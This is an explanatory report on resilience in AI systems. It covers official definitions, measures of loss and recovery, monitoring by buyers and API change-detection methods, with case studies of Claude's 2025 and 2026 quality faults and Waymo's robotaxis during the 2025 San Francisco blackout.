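# Resilience in AI systems built in-house or bought from vendors

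## What resilience means for an AI system and how it is measured

Resilience in an AI system is the ability of the system, and of the service that depends on it, to keep its essential functions when something goes wrong, degrade safely, recover and adapt. The cause may be a power cut, a software fault, an attack, a bad update or a slow change in the data that reaches a model. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. This definition covers both a bank's fraud detector and a chatbot.

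Engineers have long studied resilience in hospitals, spacecraft programmes and computer networks. AI adds some difficulties. A conventional program that breaks will often stop or show an error, whereas a model can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse. Many organisations also buy the AI they rely on, and the supplier holds most of what anyone would need to diagnose or repair it.

### The official definitions

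NIST publishes a voluntary framework for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), describes resilience in two ways. By the first, a system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or if it can keep its functions through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". By the second, resilience is the ability to "return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event".

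Withstanding disruption, degrading gracefully and returning to normal are separate abilities. If an insurer's model for sorting incoming claims loses a data feed and the insurer permanently switches to a short list of rules, the service has degraded gracefully but has not returned to normal. If the model instead crashes every night and restarts cleanly every morning, it returns to normal each time but has not withstood whatever caused the crash.

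NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those changes don't concern resilience, but the revision could still reword the definition, so contracts that quote the 2023 wording should include its date.

NIST's glossary gives a fuller definition from computer security, where a system has *cyber resiliency* if it can "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" trouble, whether that is an attack, a break-in that has already succeeded, heavy strain or some other difficult condition. For the insurer, anticipating might mean learning that the supplier will retire the current model and testing its successor early. Withstanding is sorting claims at the usual standard in the week after a storm, when three times as many arrive. Recovering is restoring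 the sorter after an outage, and adapting is changing the instructions or the routing after the model makes mistakes on a new claim form. NIST wrote the definition for any system that depends on computing, and it applies to AI without changes.

Policy writers also use "resilience" to mean society's ability to adapt to AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes the draft as using the word to mean protection against AI-enabled attacks such as deepfake phishing.

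### Robustness, reliability, fault tolerance and security

NIST, using a definition from an international standard, describes robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. A speech recogniser that transcribes a call from a busy street as well as one from a quiet office is robust, even though it had nothing to recover from. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (Wang, Zhang and Li, 2026) is about radio networks, but its terms also apply to AI systems. It adds the condition that a robust system withstands a disturbance without changing its behaviour or configuration, while an adaptable system changes them. The paper counts robustness as one part of resilience, whereas NIST places robustness under validity and reliability and says only that resilience "relates to" it.

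Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Reliability and resilience don't imply each other. A fraud model might run for three years without a fault, then stay down for a month after its only server dies because nobody kept a copy of the trained model. That system was reliable but not resilient. A chatbot that crashes twice a day but is back within seconds is resilient but not reliable. Wang and colleagues define reliability as a statistic over many possible runs (how likely performance is to drop below the intended level) and say that resilience concerns what happens within a single run once performance has dropped.

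Fault tolerance is the ability to keep working when a component fails. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, treat it as part of resilience, along with redundancy, anomaly detection and reconfiguration. For example, a set of roadside cameras, each with its own detection model, can keep counting traffic after one camera fails if its neighbours cover the junction. Running three copies of a model on three servers protects against the loss of a server, but not against a mistake in the model, since all three copies make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues separate redundancy (more than one way to perform a function) from diversity (ways that differ in kind). Fault tolerance also may not help when a model's answers are out of date because the world has changed, since every component may still be working correctly.

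Security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system by preventing unauthorised access and use. If a thief copies a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves), security has failed, but users still get the same answers as before. Sen and Dasgupta distinguish security mechanisms, which aim to prevent a compromise, from resilience mechanisms, which keep things running when prevention is incomplete. In *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues also assume that intruders sometimes get in despite the best protection. NIST's AI framework instead states that security "includes resilience", which is awkward because many disruptions involve no adversary. *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, MeriTalk's account of a NIST workshop report on AI incidents, notes that a technically secure system can still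 do harm through incorrect outputs or unsafe decisions. A buyer therefore learns little about resilience from a supplier's security certificate.

### Woods's four senses of the word

Some of the confusion comes from the word itself. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, sorted its technical uses into four groups. David Woods is an engineer at Ohio State University who helped to start the field of resilience engineering, and his groups are:

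- **Rebound**: a return to equilibrium after a shock. The claims sorter is back at its usual accuracy the day after an outage.
- **Robustness**: the capacity to absorb disturbances that the designers foresaw. Slides by Woods on the site of the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), specify "well-modeled disruptions". The sorter copes with blurred scans because its builder trained it on blurred scans.
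- **Graceful extensibility**: the capacity to stretch when a surprise pushes a system past its boundaries. A flood brings a kind of claim that nobody planned for, and the insurer pulls clerks off other work and changes which claims go to the model.
- **Sustained adaptability**: the capacity to go on adapting over repeated cycles of change. Ten years, three suppliers and two changes in the law later, the insurer still sorts its claims on time.

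Woods's own interest is in graceful extensibility. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines it in contrast to brittleness, a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system beyond what it can handle. Woods argues for monitoring saturation, which is how much of a system's room for manoeuvre current demands have already used up. A saturated system may look healthy until the next event.

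He also lists three ways systems become brittle. An organisation can run out of ways to respond as problems cascade. Its departments can each meet their own goals while making the others' work harder. Or it can stick with an approach that used to work and explain away the evidence against it, as he thinks happened before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

Graceful extensibility means finding capacity that was not in the plan. It is easy to confuse with graceful degradation, which is a planned reduction to a lower but safe level of service. For example, an insurer that degrades gracefully has decided beforehand which claims can wait.

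Woods's evidence comes from case studies of emergency departments, urban firefighting, military history and the running of large websites. These mostly show people improvising, so applying the theory to AI is an inference. It looks sound enough, because a trained model with fixed weights cannot call in colleagues or renegotiate a deadline, and most of the extensibility in an AI service therefore lies with the staff around the model. The model may have been meant to replace those same staff. Woods warns that organisations under production pressure cut such resources without noticing what they were for, and that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise.

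Woods (2018) argues in *Resilience is a Verb* that resilience refers to what a system can do when conditions change in future, rather than something it has. If that is right, a test that a model passed in March is weak evidence of how it will handle a surprise in July.

### Where the official definitions disagree

NIST's glossary lists about ten official US definitions of resilience. The comparison below covers several of them, along with the cyber-resiliency definition and the two accounts from the AI framework.

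| Definition | What counts as trouble | Reduced service | Recovery | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI framework, "withstand" account | Unexpected events and changes | Acceptable | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AI framework, "return" account | Unexpected adverse events | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |
| Cyber resiliency | Adverse conditions, stresses, attacks, compromises | Not mentioned | Required | Required |
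| SP 800-30 (risk assessment) | Attacks only | Acceptable | Required, and fast | Not mentioned |
| SP 800-39 (security risk management) | Adverse conditions or stress | Acceptable | Required, in time for the mission | Not mentioned |
| SP 800-34 (contingency planning) | Any change in the environment | Not mentioned | Required | Required |
| System Engineering Handbook | Adversity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

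Under the SP 800-30 wording, a supplier's faulty update falls outside resilience because it is not an attack. The handbook defines resilience as the ability to "maintain required capability in the face of adversity", which is roughly what Woods calls robustness. The "return" account in the AI framework corresponds to his rebound, and "adapt" in the cyber-resiliency definition comes closest to his sustained adaptability. Graceful extensibility has no clear counterpart in the table.

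The definitions also differ on what must be resilient. Most concern a system, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, focuses on the business. OCC (2026) asks examiners to consider whether a bank can detect, contain, recover from and remediate AI failures "while continuing critical business processes". The document calls AI "super intelligence", now the US government's term for it. By that standard, a bank can be resilient with its AI switched off if critical processes such as lending continue.

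Another glossary entry, from a report on critical infrastructure, defines resilience as the ability to reduce the magnitude or duration of disruptive events. An advantage of this definition is that it makes resilience measurable.

### The performance curve

Let $Q(t)$ be the quality of a service at time $t$, say the share of requests that get a correct answer, and let $Q_0$ be its normal level. A disruption begins at $t_0$, quality falls, and at $t_1$ it is back to normal. The loss is the area between the normal level and the curve:

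$$L = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \bigl[Q_0 - Q(t)\bigr]\,dt$$

If $Q$ is a fraction and time is in hours, $L$ is measured in hours' worth of correct answers. One hour's worth is the number of correct answers a perfect system would give in an hour of steady traffic.

If a system that is normally 95% correct goes down completely for two hours, it loses $0.95 \times 2 = 1.9$ hours' worth of correct answers. If it instead stays up but falls to 90% correct for four weeks (672 hours), it loses $0.05 \times 672 = 33.6$ hours' worth. The drop in accuracy loses almost eighteen times as many correct answers as the outage, although people are more likely to remember the outage.

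The loss depends on whether $Q$ describes the model or the service. If clerks correctly handle 40% of the requests during the two-hour outage, the model's loss is still 1.9, but the service's loss is only $(0.95 - 0.40) \times 2 = 1.1$. Fallbacks, the alternative paths that take over when the AI component fails, affect only the service's curve.

A single area also hides the shape of the curve. A five-point dip that lasts 38 hours has the same $L$ as the two-hour outage, and for a service that dispatches ambulances the two are nowhere near equal. Wang and colleagues therefore record depth and duration separately, and they mark two thresholds on the curve: the intended level and a lower, minimum-required level. Between the two the service is degraded, and below the minimum it is interrupted. (A related idea in bank regulation is the impact tolerance, the largest disruption that an organisation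 has decided in advance it can accept.)

The more serious omission is that $L$ gives a wrong answer and a missing answer the same weight, although an unnoticed wrong answer can do far more harm because somebody acts on it. Suppose the system receives 1,000 requests an hour, a missing answer does 1 unit of harm, and a wrong answer that nobody catches does $k$ units. The outage leaves 2,000 requests unanswered but spares users the 100 wrong answers the system would normally have given, so the added harm is $2{,}000 - 100k$. The bad month turns 33,600 right answers into wrong ones, which adds $33{,}600k$. With $k = 1$ the totals are 1,900 and 33,600, the same comparison as before. With $k = 5$ they are 1,500 and 168,000, and the slow fault is 112 times as bad as the outage. At $k = 20$ the outage adds no harm, because a system that errs once in twenty answers then does as much harm as having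 no system. Silent degradation, in which outputs get worse while the service stays available and looks normal, therefore deserves more attention than it would get if judged by uptime figures.

Average accuracy can also hide how errors are distributed. A fall from 95% to 90% might mean slightly worse answers for everyone, or it might mean that requests in one language, about a twentieth of the traffic, no longer get any correct answers. NIST's framework notes that accuracy measurements may break results down by segment of the data, which would be the only way to tell these two cases apart.

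$L$ also doesn't measure what Woods cares about, because it is calculated from a disruption that has already happened. If two insurers each lost nothing last year, their scores will be identical until a flood comes, even if one has clerks to spare and the other has every clerk fully occupied.

### Recovery time and recovery point

Recovery time is the time from the disruption until acceptable service returns. The recovery point is the moment to which an organisation can restore its data; it loses whatever it recorded after that. If a database fails at 14:00, the last usable backup dates from 02:00 and service returns at 17:00, the recovery time is three hours, the recovery point is 02:00 and the organisation loses twelve hours of records. A short recovery time does not guarantee a recent recovery point, since a team can restore a week-old backup in minutes.

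The acceptable recovery time depends on the use, and the SP 800-39 definition specifies only a time frame "consistent with mission needs". An AI system has more to restore than an ordinary database. This can include the model's weights, its configuration, its standing instructions and any documents it uses. An old model with new instructions may not behave like the system that went down.

Silent faults complicate both measures. In the four-week example, suppose that engineers need one hour to fix the problem once somebody has noticed it. The recovery time is four weeks if counted from the disruption, but one hour in an incident report that starts the clock at detection. If the insurer stored the model's wrong decisions in its records, last night's backup contains nearly four weeks of them. The recovery point then has to be before the fault began, unless someone finds and corrects the bad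 entries one at a time.

### What a builder can reach and what a buyer can

An organization that builds its own AI system holds the weights and can retrain or replace them. It also has the training data, so it can check whether that data lacked a new kind of input. It has logs of what the system did for each request. Because it controls releases, it can stage an update, compare versions and go back to the old one.

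A buyer usually has the inputs it sends, the outputs it gets back, whatever documents the supplier provides, and the contract. It can clean or filter the inputs, check the outputs, and route work to people or to another product. It usually cannot find out why answers changed, and it may not hear that the supplier released a new version. The contract has to provide for anything more, such as notice of changes, access to logs, the right to stay on an older version, or help with leaving.

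Many organisations fall between building and buying. A company that builds its own claims sorter on a supplier's language model writes the instructions and routing but buys the model. One that downloads a model with published weights can freeze the version and keep a copy, but it may know nothing about the training data. Official guidance has begun to reflect these positions. NIST's *AI Research* page on security and resilience lists planned sets of security controls for organisations that use or adapt generative AI, those that fine-tune predictive models, users of AI agents, and developers.

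Responsibilities during an incident are less settled. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop stressed that responders need visibility into deployed systems and clear responsibilities across vendors. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users as a topic for future work.

A buyer can still plot its own performance curve from outputs alone if it is willing to pay for the checking. Suppose the insurer has a clerk verify 100 randomly chosen decisions by the sorter each day and raises an alarm at ten or more errors. While the system is 95% correct, chance alone will set off the alarm on about 3 days in 100. At 90%, the alarm will go off on about 55 days in 100, so the insurer will notice the drop within three days roughly nine times out of ten. Catching it after three days limits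 the loss to 3.6 hours' worth of correct answers instead of 33.6, provided the insurer has somewhere else to send the claims.

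## Claude in August and September 2025: worse answers from a service that stayed up

For about a month in 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, got worse answers, although the service never went down. The cause was three overlapping faults in the software and hardware that run the models. None of them changed a model's weights, and a monitor that checked only whether Claude replied would not have detected the problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains the faults in more technical detail than the company usually publishes, but it doesn't state how much less accurate the affected answers were.

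### Three overlapping faults

The first fault began on 5 August, when a routing error started sending some ordinary short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version of its Sonnet 4 model. That version had a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The misrouted requests got worse answers. At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way the system spreads requests over servers, and unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour of 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

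Some users were affected more than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that if the wrong server answered a request, it would probably get the follow-ups too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Customers who reached Claude through a cloud platform had far less trouble, with misrouting peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but the rollout took until 16 September on its own platform and Google's, and until 18 September on Amazon's.

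The second fault was a bad configuration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then choosing one, and these servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back. It didn't affect the cloud platforms.

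The third fault was a bug in "approximate top-k", a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround for another problem had been hiding it. Anthropic's models calculate token probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two steps that should have identified the same token as most probable could then give different results, and that token sometimes dropped out altogether. Engineers noticed a case of this in December 2024 and added the workaround. In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), they deployed code that fixed the precision problem and they removed the workaround, which exposed the top-k bug.

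Whether this bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back that model's code on 4 September. It rolled back the code for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching problems. It also did so for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers couldn't reproduce the bug on that model. The company then switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

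Customers learned the details of two of the faults on 9 September, five weeks after the first had begun, when Anthropic described them in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

The performance curve gives a rough estimate of the routing error's effect. If, as a guess, affected requests fell from 90% correct to 60%, then 24 days with 0.8% of requests affected would lose 1.4 hours' worth of correct answers. The six days up to the fix would lose another 6.9, assuming every hour was as bad as the worst one. Together, that equals an outage of about nine hours at most. Hardly anyone would have noticed the loss if it had been spread evenly, but a programmer whose requests went to a wrong server all afternoon certainly would have.

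### Why the checks missed them

Anthropic already checked Claude with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and it released changes to small "canary" groups first. (These groups differ from a canary set, the fixed list of test questions described below.) The evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it writes a stray character in a program and then corrects it, a benchmark that grades only the finished program records a success. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

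Staff couldn't isolate the faults from user reports either. In early August, the level of complaints looked normal. Later, the symptoms differed by model, platform and day, and some users got much worse answers while others saw normal performance. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with a standard load-balancing change. Privacy controls, though a good policy, also made diagnosis harder by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

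Ordinary server monitoring would not have filled the gap. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 53% of its verified public AI incidents as silent, and points out that error rates, response times and availability probes measure whether a system responds rather than how well. The percentage deserves some caution because faults that go unnoticed are not reported.

Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, continuous quality evaluations on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

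### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later Anthropic was explaining another run of complaints. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, the company traced them to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long spells of thinking could make the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
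- On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The program should have done this once per session, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

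The models and the API, the interface that other companies' programs use, were unaffected. The problem therefore hit customers who had bought the finished product but not those who had built their own software on the API.

Several of the 2025 gaps recurred in 2026. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect again looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first couldn't separate the reports from normal variation, and its evaluations and its staff's own use didn't reproduce the problems. The complaints lasted six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). When Nolan (2026) reported on them on 14 April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Anthropic had reversed the first change and fixed the second. It made the third change two days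 later.

Staff were also testing something different from what customers had. Two unrelated internal changes hid the idle-session bug from staff, even when they tried public builds. The bug got past code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use inside the company, and finding the cause took more than a week.

The change of 4 March was a different sort of failure, because Anthropic knew about the trade-off but misjudged what users wanted. Its tests had shown slightly lower quality at medium effort, and it announced the change inside the product, so better detection wouldn't have helped much.

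The short-answer instruction is the most useful case for anyone designing tests. It passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only later, when engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic has since said it will run a broad suite of evaluations for every change to these instructions, have more staff use the public build, and add gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before rolling out further.

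### Canary sets and the number of questions they need

A buyer can't inspect Anthropic's servers, but it can keep a canary set, which is a group of tasks like its real ones with answers that a person or program can grade. The buyer runs the tasks while the service is working well to get a baseline, then reruns them on a schedule, through the same product and settings its staff use, to check whether the score has fallen.

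The difficulty is that a fault affecting a few requests hardly moves an average. If affected requests lose 30 points from a base of 90%, then 16% affected lowers the average by 4.8 points and 0.8% affected lowers it by 0.24. With a true accuracy of $p_0$ before and $p_1$ after, the number of questions needed in each period is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\bigr]}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

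The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real drop of that size. Because the drop is squared in the denominator, detecting a fault that affects a twentieth as many requests takes several hundred times as many questions.

| Requests affected | Fall in the average | Questions per period, new ones each time | Questions, same ones each time, no random variation |
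|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 points | about 30 | about 25 |
| 16% | 4.8 points | about 740 | about 165 |
| 0.8% | 0.24 points | about 250,000 | about 3,300 |

The first row represents the programmer on the wrong server, and it explains how users could be sure of a problem that didn't show in the averages. A supplier can get the same view by testing each group of servers separately, while a buyer sees only a mixture of answers from all of them. The supplier can also count misrouted requests from its logs, without grading any answers.

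The last column shows the benefit of asking the same questions every time. Only the answers that change matter then, and if six change, they would all get better or all get worse by chance about 3 times in 100. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) develops this kind of comparison, known as McNemar's test, to check whether an optimised copy of a model is worse than the original, and finds that it can detect accuracy drops as small as 0.3%.

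But the column assumes that unaffected requests get the same mark every time, and real models vary from run to run. If 5% of questions go from right to wrong by chance and another 5% go from wrong to right, catching the 4.8-point fall takes about 500 questions rather than 165, and catching the 0.24-point fall takes about 140,000 rather than 3,300. Even this modest noise makes the August fault practically undetectable with a canary set, because no buyer will grade 140,000 answers a day.

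A daily test at the 5% level raises a false alarm about every twenty days, and an hourly one raises more than one a day, so it makes sense to confirm an alarm with a second run before moving any work. With sticky routing, each question should start a new session, or one server may answer the whole set. Finding the idle-session bug of 2026 would have required a test that opened a session, waited over an hour and then continued working, which a list of single questions doesn't do.

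### Watching outputs and inputs without an answer key

Some symptoms can be detected without grading answers. If one English answer in a thousand contains Thai characters and the normal rate is close to zero, a simple filter over 3,000 live answers has a 95% chance of catching at least one. The buyer can run such a filter on all its traffic for almost nothing. *Evaluation Blindness* also recommends monitoring the distribution of answer lengths, how closely answers resemble earlier ones and, for systems that look up documents, how up to date those documents are.

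Indirect measures of quality can mislead, though. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, over 100 turns of dialogue. Accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty, while a score for the stability of its answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) had better results estimating quality from the probabilities that a model assigns to its own tokens. For several models, these estimates closely tracked another model's ratings across categories of conversation (correlations up to 0.91), but for others they didn't. A buyer would have to check any such signal against graded answers before trusting it.

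A canary set holds the questions fixed, so it can't show that the real questions have changed. Input drift tests do that. A common one is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts inputs into bins and compares each bin's current share $p_i$ with its share $q_i$ in a baseline period:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Say an insurer's claims used to be 60% motor, 30% home and 10% travel, and this month they are 50%, 30% and 20%. Motor contributes $(-0.10)\ln(0.50/0.60) = 0.018$, home contributes nothing and travel contributes $0.10\ln 2 = 0.069$, so the index is about 0.09. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 is a minor shift and a value over 0.25 is a major one. If travel claims rose to 30% and motor fell to 40%, the index would be 0.30.

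The rule of thumb ignores sample size. With ten bins and only 100 claims in each period, chance alone gives an average PSI of around 0.18. The index also has nothing to do with right answers. If the insurer changes its rules on what counts as storm damage, the same claims arrive and the PSI stays flat while the model becomes wrong. (A hospital's risk model can drift in either way.)

None of the three Claude faults of 2025 would have changed an input PSI, because customers were asking what they always asked. Using both tests helps a buyer tell where a change came from. If the canary score falls while inputs stay steady, that suggests a change on the supplier's side. Shifting inputs with a steady canary score suggest that the buyer's own work has changed and the canary set needs new questions.

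### Auditing a model through its interface

Grading is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to tell from the replies alone whether a model has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected two batches of replies to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of a model and one from a commercial interface. (The trusted batch can also come from the same interface at an earlier date.) Let $k$ score how many positions in two replies match. For replies $y, y'$ from one batch and $z, z'$ from the other, the distance is

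$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

The distance is large when replies resemble others in their own batch more than those in the other batch. To check whether it could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the batches many times and count how often a random split gives a distance at least as large.

With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of catching a change such as watermarking or quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) for Meta's Llama models as different from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost under a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

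A flagged endpoint is different, but not necessarily worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance and the gap in accuracy on coding problems. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes one endpoint that this kind of test flagged every time because the interface left out a space at the start of each reply. The paper's own method sends each prompt once and ranks the reply against 100 replies from a local copy of the model. The prompts are ordinary user questions, which a dishonest supplier would struggle to recognise as a test. The method was good at detecting a hidden instruction or a completely different model, but it and the rival tests were close to useless at detecting 8-bit quantised versions of Google's Gemma and Mistral's 7B model.

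Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. The one in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends the letter "x", asks for one token back and records the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. Its AUC, the chance that a test scores a changed model above an unchanged one, was 0.915 at an estimated $0.14 a year, compared with 0.670 at $146 for the 2024 test. Guessing would score 0.5. Over more than four months, the method found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints. The researchers contacted four providers, and none confirmed a change. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said that it makes changes regularly. The method also works only on endpoints that return token probabilities, which were just 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models.

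Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. They look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are tied. With randomness set to zero, a model nearly always starts its reply with the same token, but at a tie it alternates between the two. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. Using five such prompts with three replies each, they reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The closest text-only method cost $67 and reached 0.88. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, they found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of these, in which the provider had redirected a model's name to an entirely different model. They found usable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

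The paper cites the 2025 Claude faults as a reason for its research, but its method would probably have missed the routing error. The method samples fifteen replies at a time. With 16% of requests affected, two or three of those replies would come from a wrong server, and with 0.8% affected, most samples would contain none. The paper also counts only changes that lasted at least four days.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for a supplier that swaps in a cheaper model for only some requests, which is statistically much closer to what happened to Sonnet 4. The test scores how unlikely the claimed model would be to produce each reply, adjusts for differences in settings that shift the whole batch, and counts the replies that still score as far too unlikely. When 10% of requests went to a substitute, 200 requests gave at least a 69% chance of detection in 13 of the 16 setups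 tested. At 5%, the median chance was about 55%. False alarms stayed below 7% on 26 endpoints that served the claimed model, and an audit cost less than $0.16 plus a few minutes on a graphics processor. One substitute, the previous release of the same model served from its developer's own platform, went almost entirely undetected on long replies, even at 25% of requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues work at a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and adapted the rival tests themselves, so independent results would be welcome.

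The main obstacle for a Claude customer is that the methods of Mei and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues need the model's weights, which Anthropic doesn't release. The customer can still compare two services that sell the same model. *KBF* (2026) compares resellers with the official interface by asking questions near the edge of what a model knows. It caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, though with so few controls the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the 2024 test to resellers and found replies that differed from the official models', but warned that passing such a test doesn't prove a service is faithful. In late August 2025 the official interface was faulty and Amazon's was nearly unaffected, so comparing them might have shown a difference worth investigating. Nobody seems to have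 tried these methods on a fault of that kind.

For now it is sensible to do as Chauvin and colleagues suggest for their probability tracker and run a cheap test often, then investigate properly when it raises an alarm. A buyer would start the investigation with the canary set, because it shows whether the answers got worse.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, engineers send a new version to a small share of traffic, compare it with the old version over the same hours, and increase the share only if the results hold up. Every request in the trial group goes to the new version, so answers from the old version don't dilute the result, and a 30-point fall can be detected with about 30 graded answers per group. Smaller falls take longer to detect. If the 3% drop of April 2026 means three points from a base of 90%, each group needs about 1,800 graded answers, or 18 days at 100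 a day, so a weekend soak period would be too short.

A small group of servers can also miss faults that appear only under certain conditions. The compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, which a lightly used group may never reach. The routing error grew after a load-balancing change that nobody thought of as a model release. Any change that can alter answers, including changes to prompts and routing, needs the same treatment.

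Rollback means going back to the last version that worked, so engineers need a complete copy of it, including the code that runs the model. Going back is quick once they know which change to undo. Anthropic needed eight days to identify and reverse the output corruption, while two other faults made the cause harder to find. Spacing changes out and logging each one makes it easier to find the change at fault. Rollback doesn't repair work already done with bad answers. To repair that work, the buyer needs records of which answers it used and when.

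A buyer can stage its own changes in the same way. Before moving to a new model, it can run the old and new ones side by side on the canary set, switch a tenth of the work first and keep the old instructions ready. Many suppliers also let customers pin a version, so that they stay on a named model until they choose to move. Pinning protects against a planned replacement, but it would not have helped in 2025, when the named models stayed the same and the systems around them broke. Notice of such changes can be agreed in the contract. The remaining option is to send the work elsewhere, which for these faults could have meant using the same model on another company's cloud.

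## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025: a fallback that ran out of capacity

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation blacked out about a third of San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopped at junctions across the city. When Waymo's software can't settle a situation with enough confidence, the car sends a question to a member of staff and waits for the reply. This fallback worked for several hours, until the questions came in faster than staff could answer them.

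### The afternoon of 20 December

The main outage began at 13:09 and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power, according to the utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), as reported by Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. At some dark signals, the car also sends a confirmation request to a remote assistant, who advises on whether to proceed but doesn't steer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

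Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 15:00 the company began calling some of them back to the depot because its own buildings had lost power. At about 17:00 confirmation requests rose well above usual, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 17:55 and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

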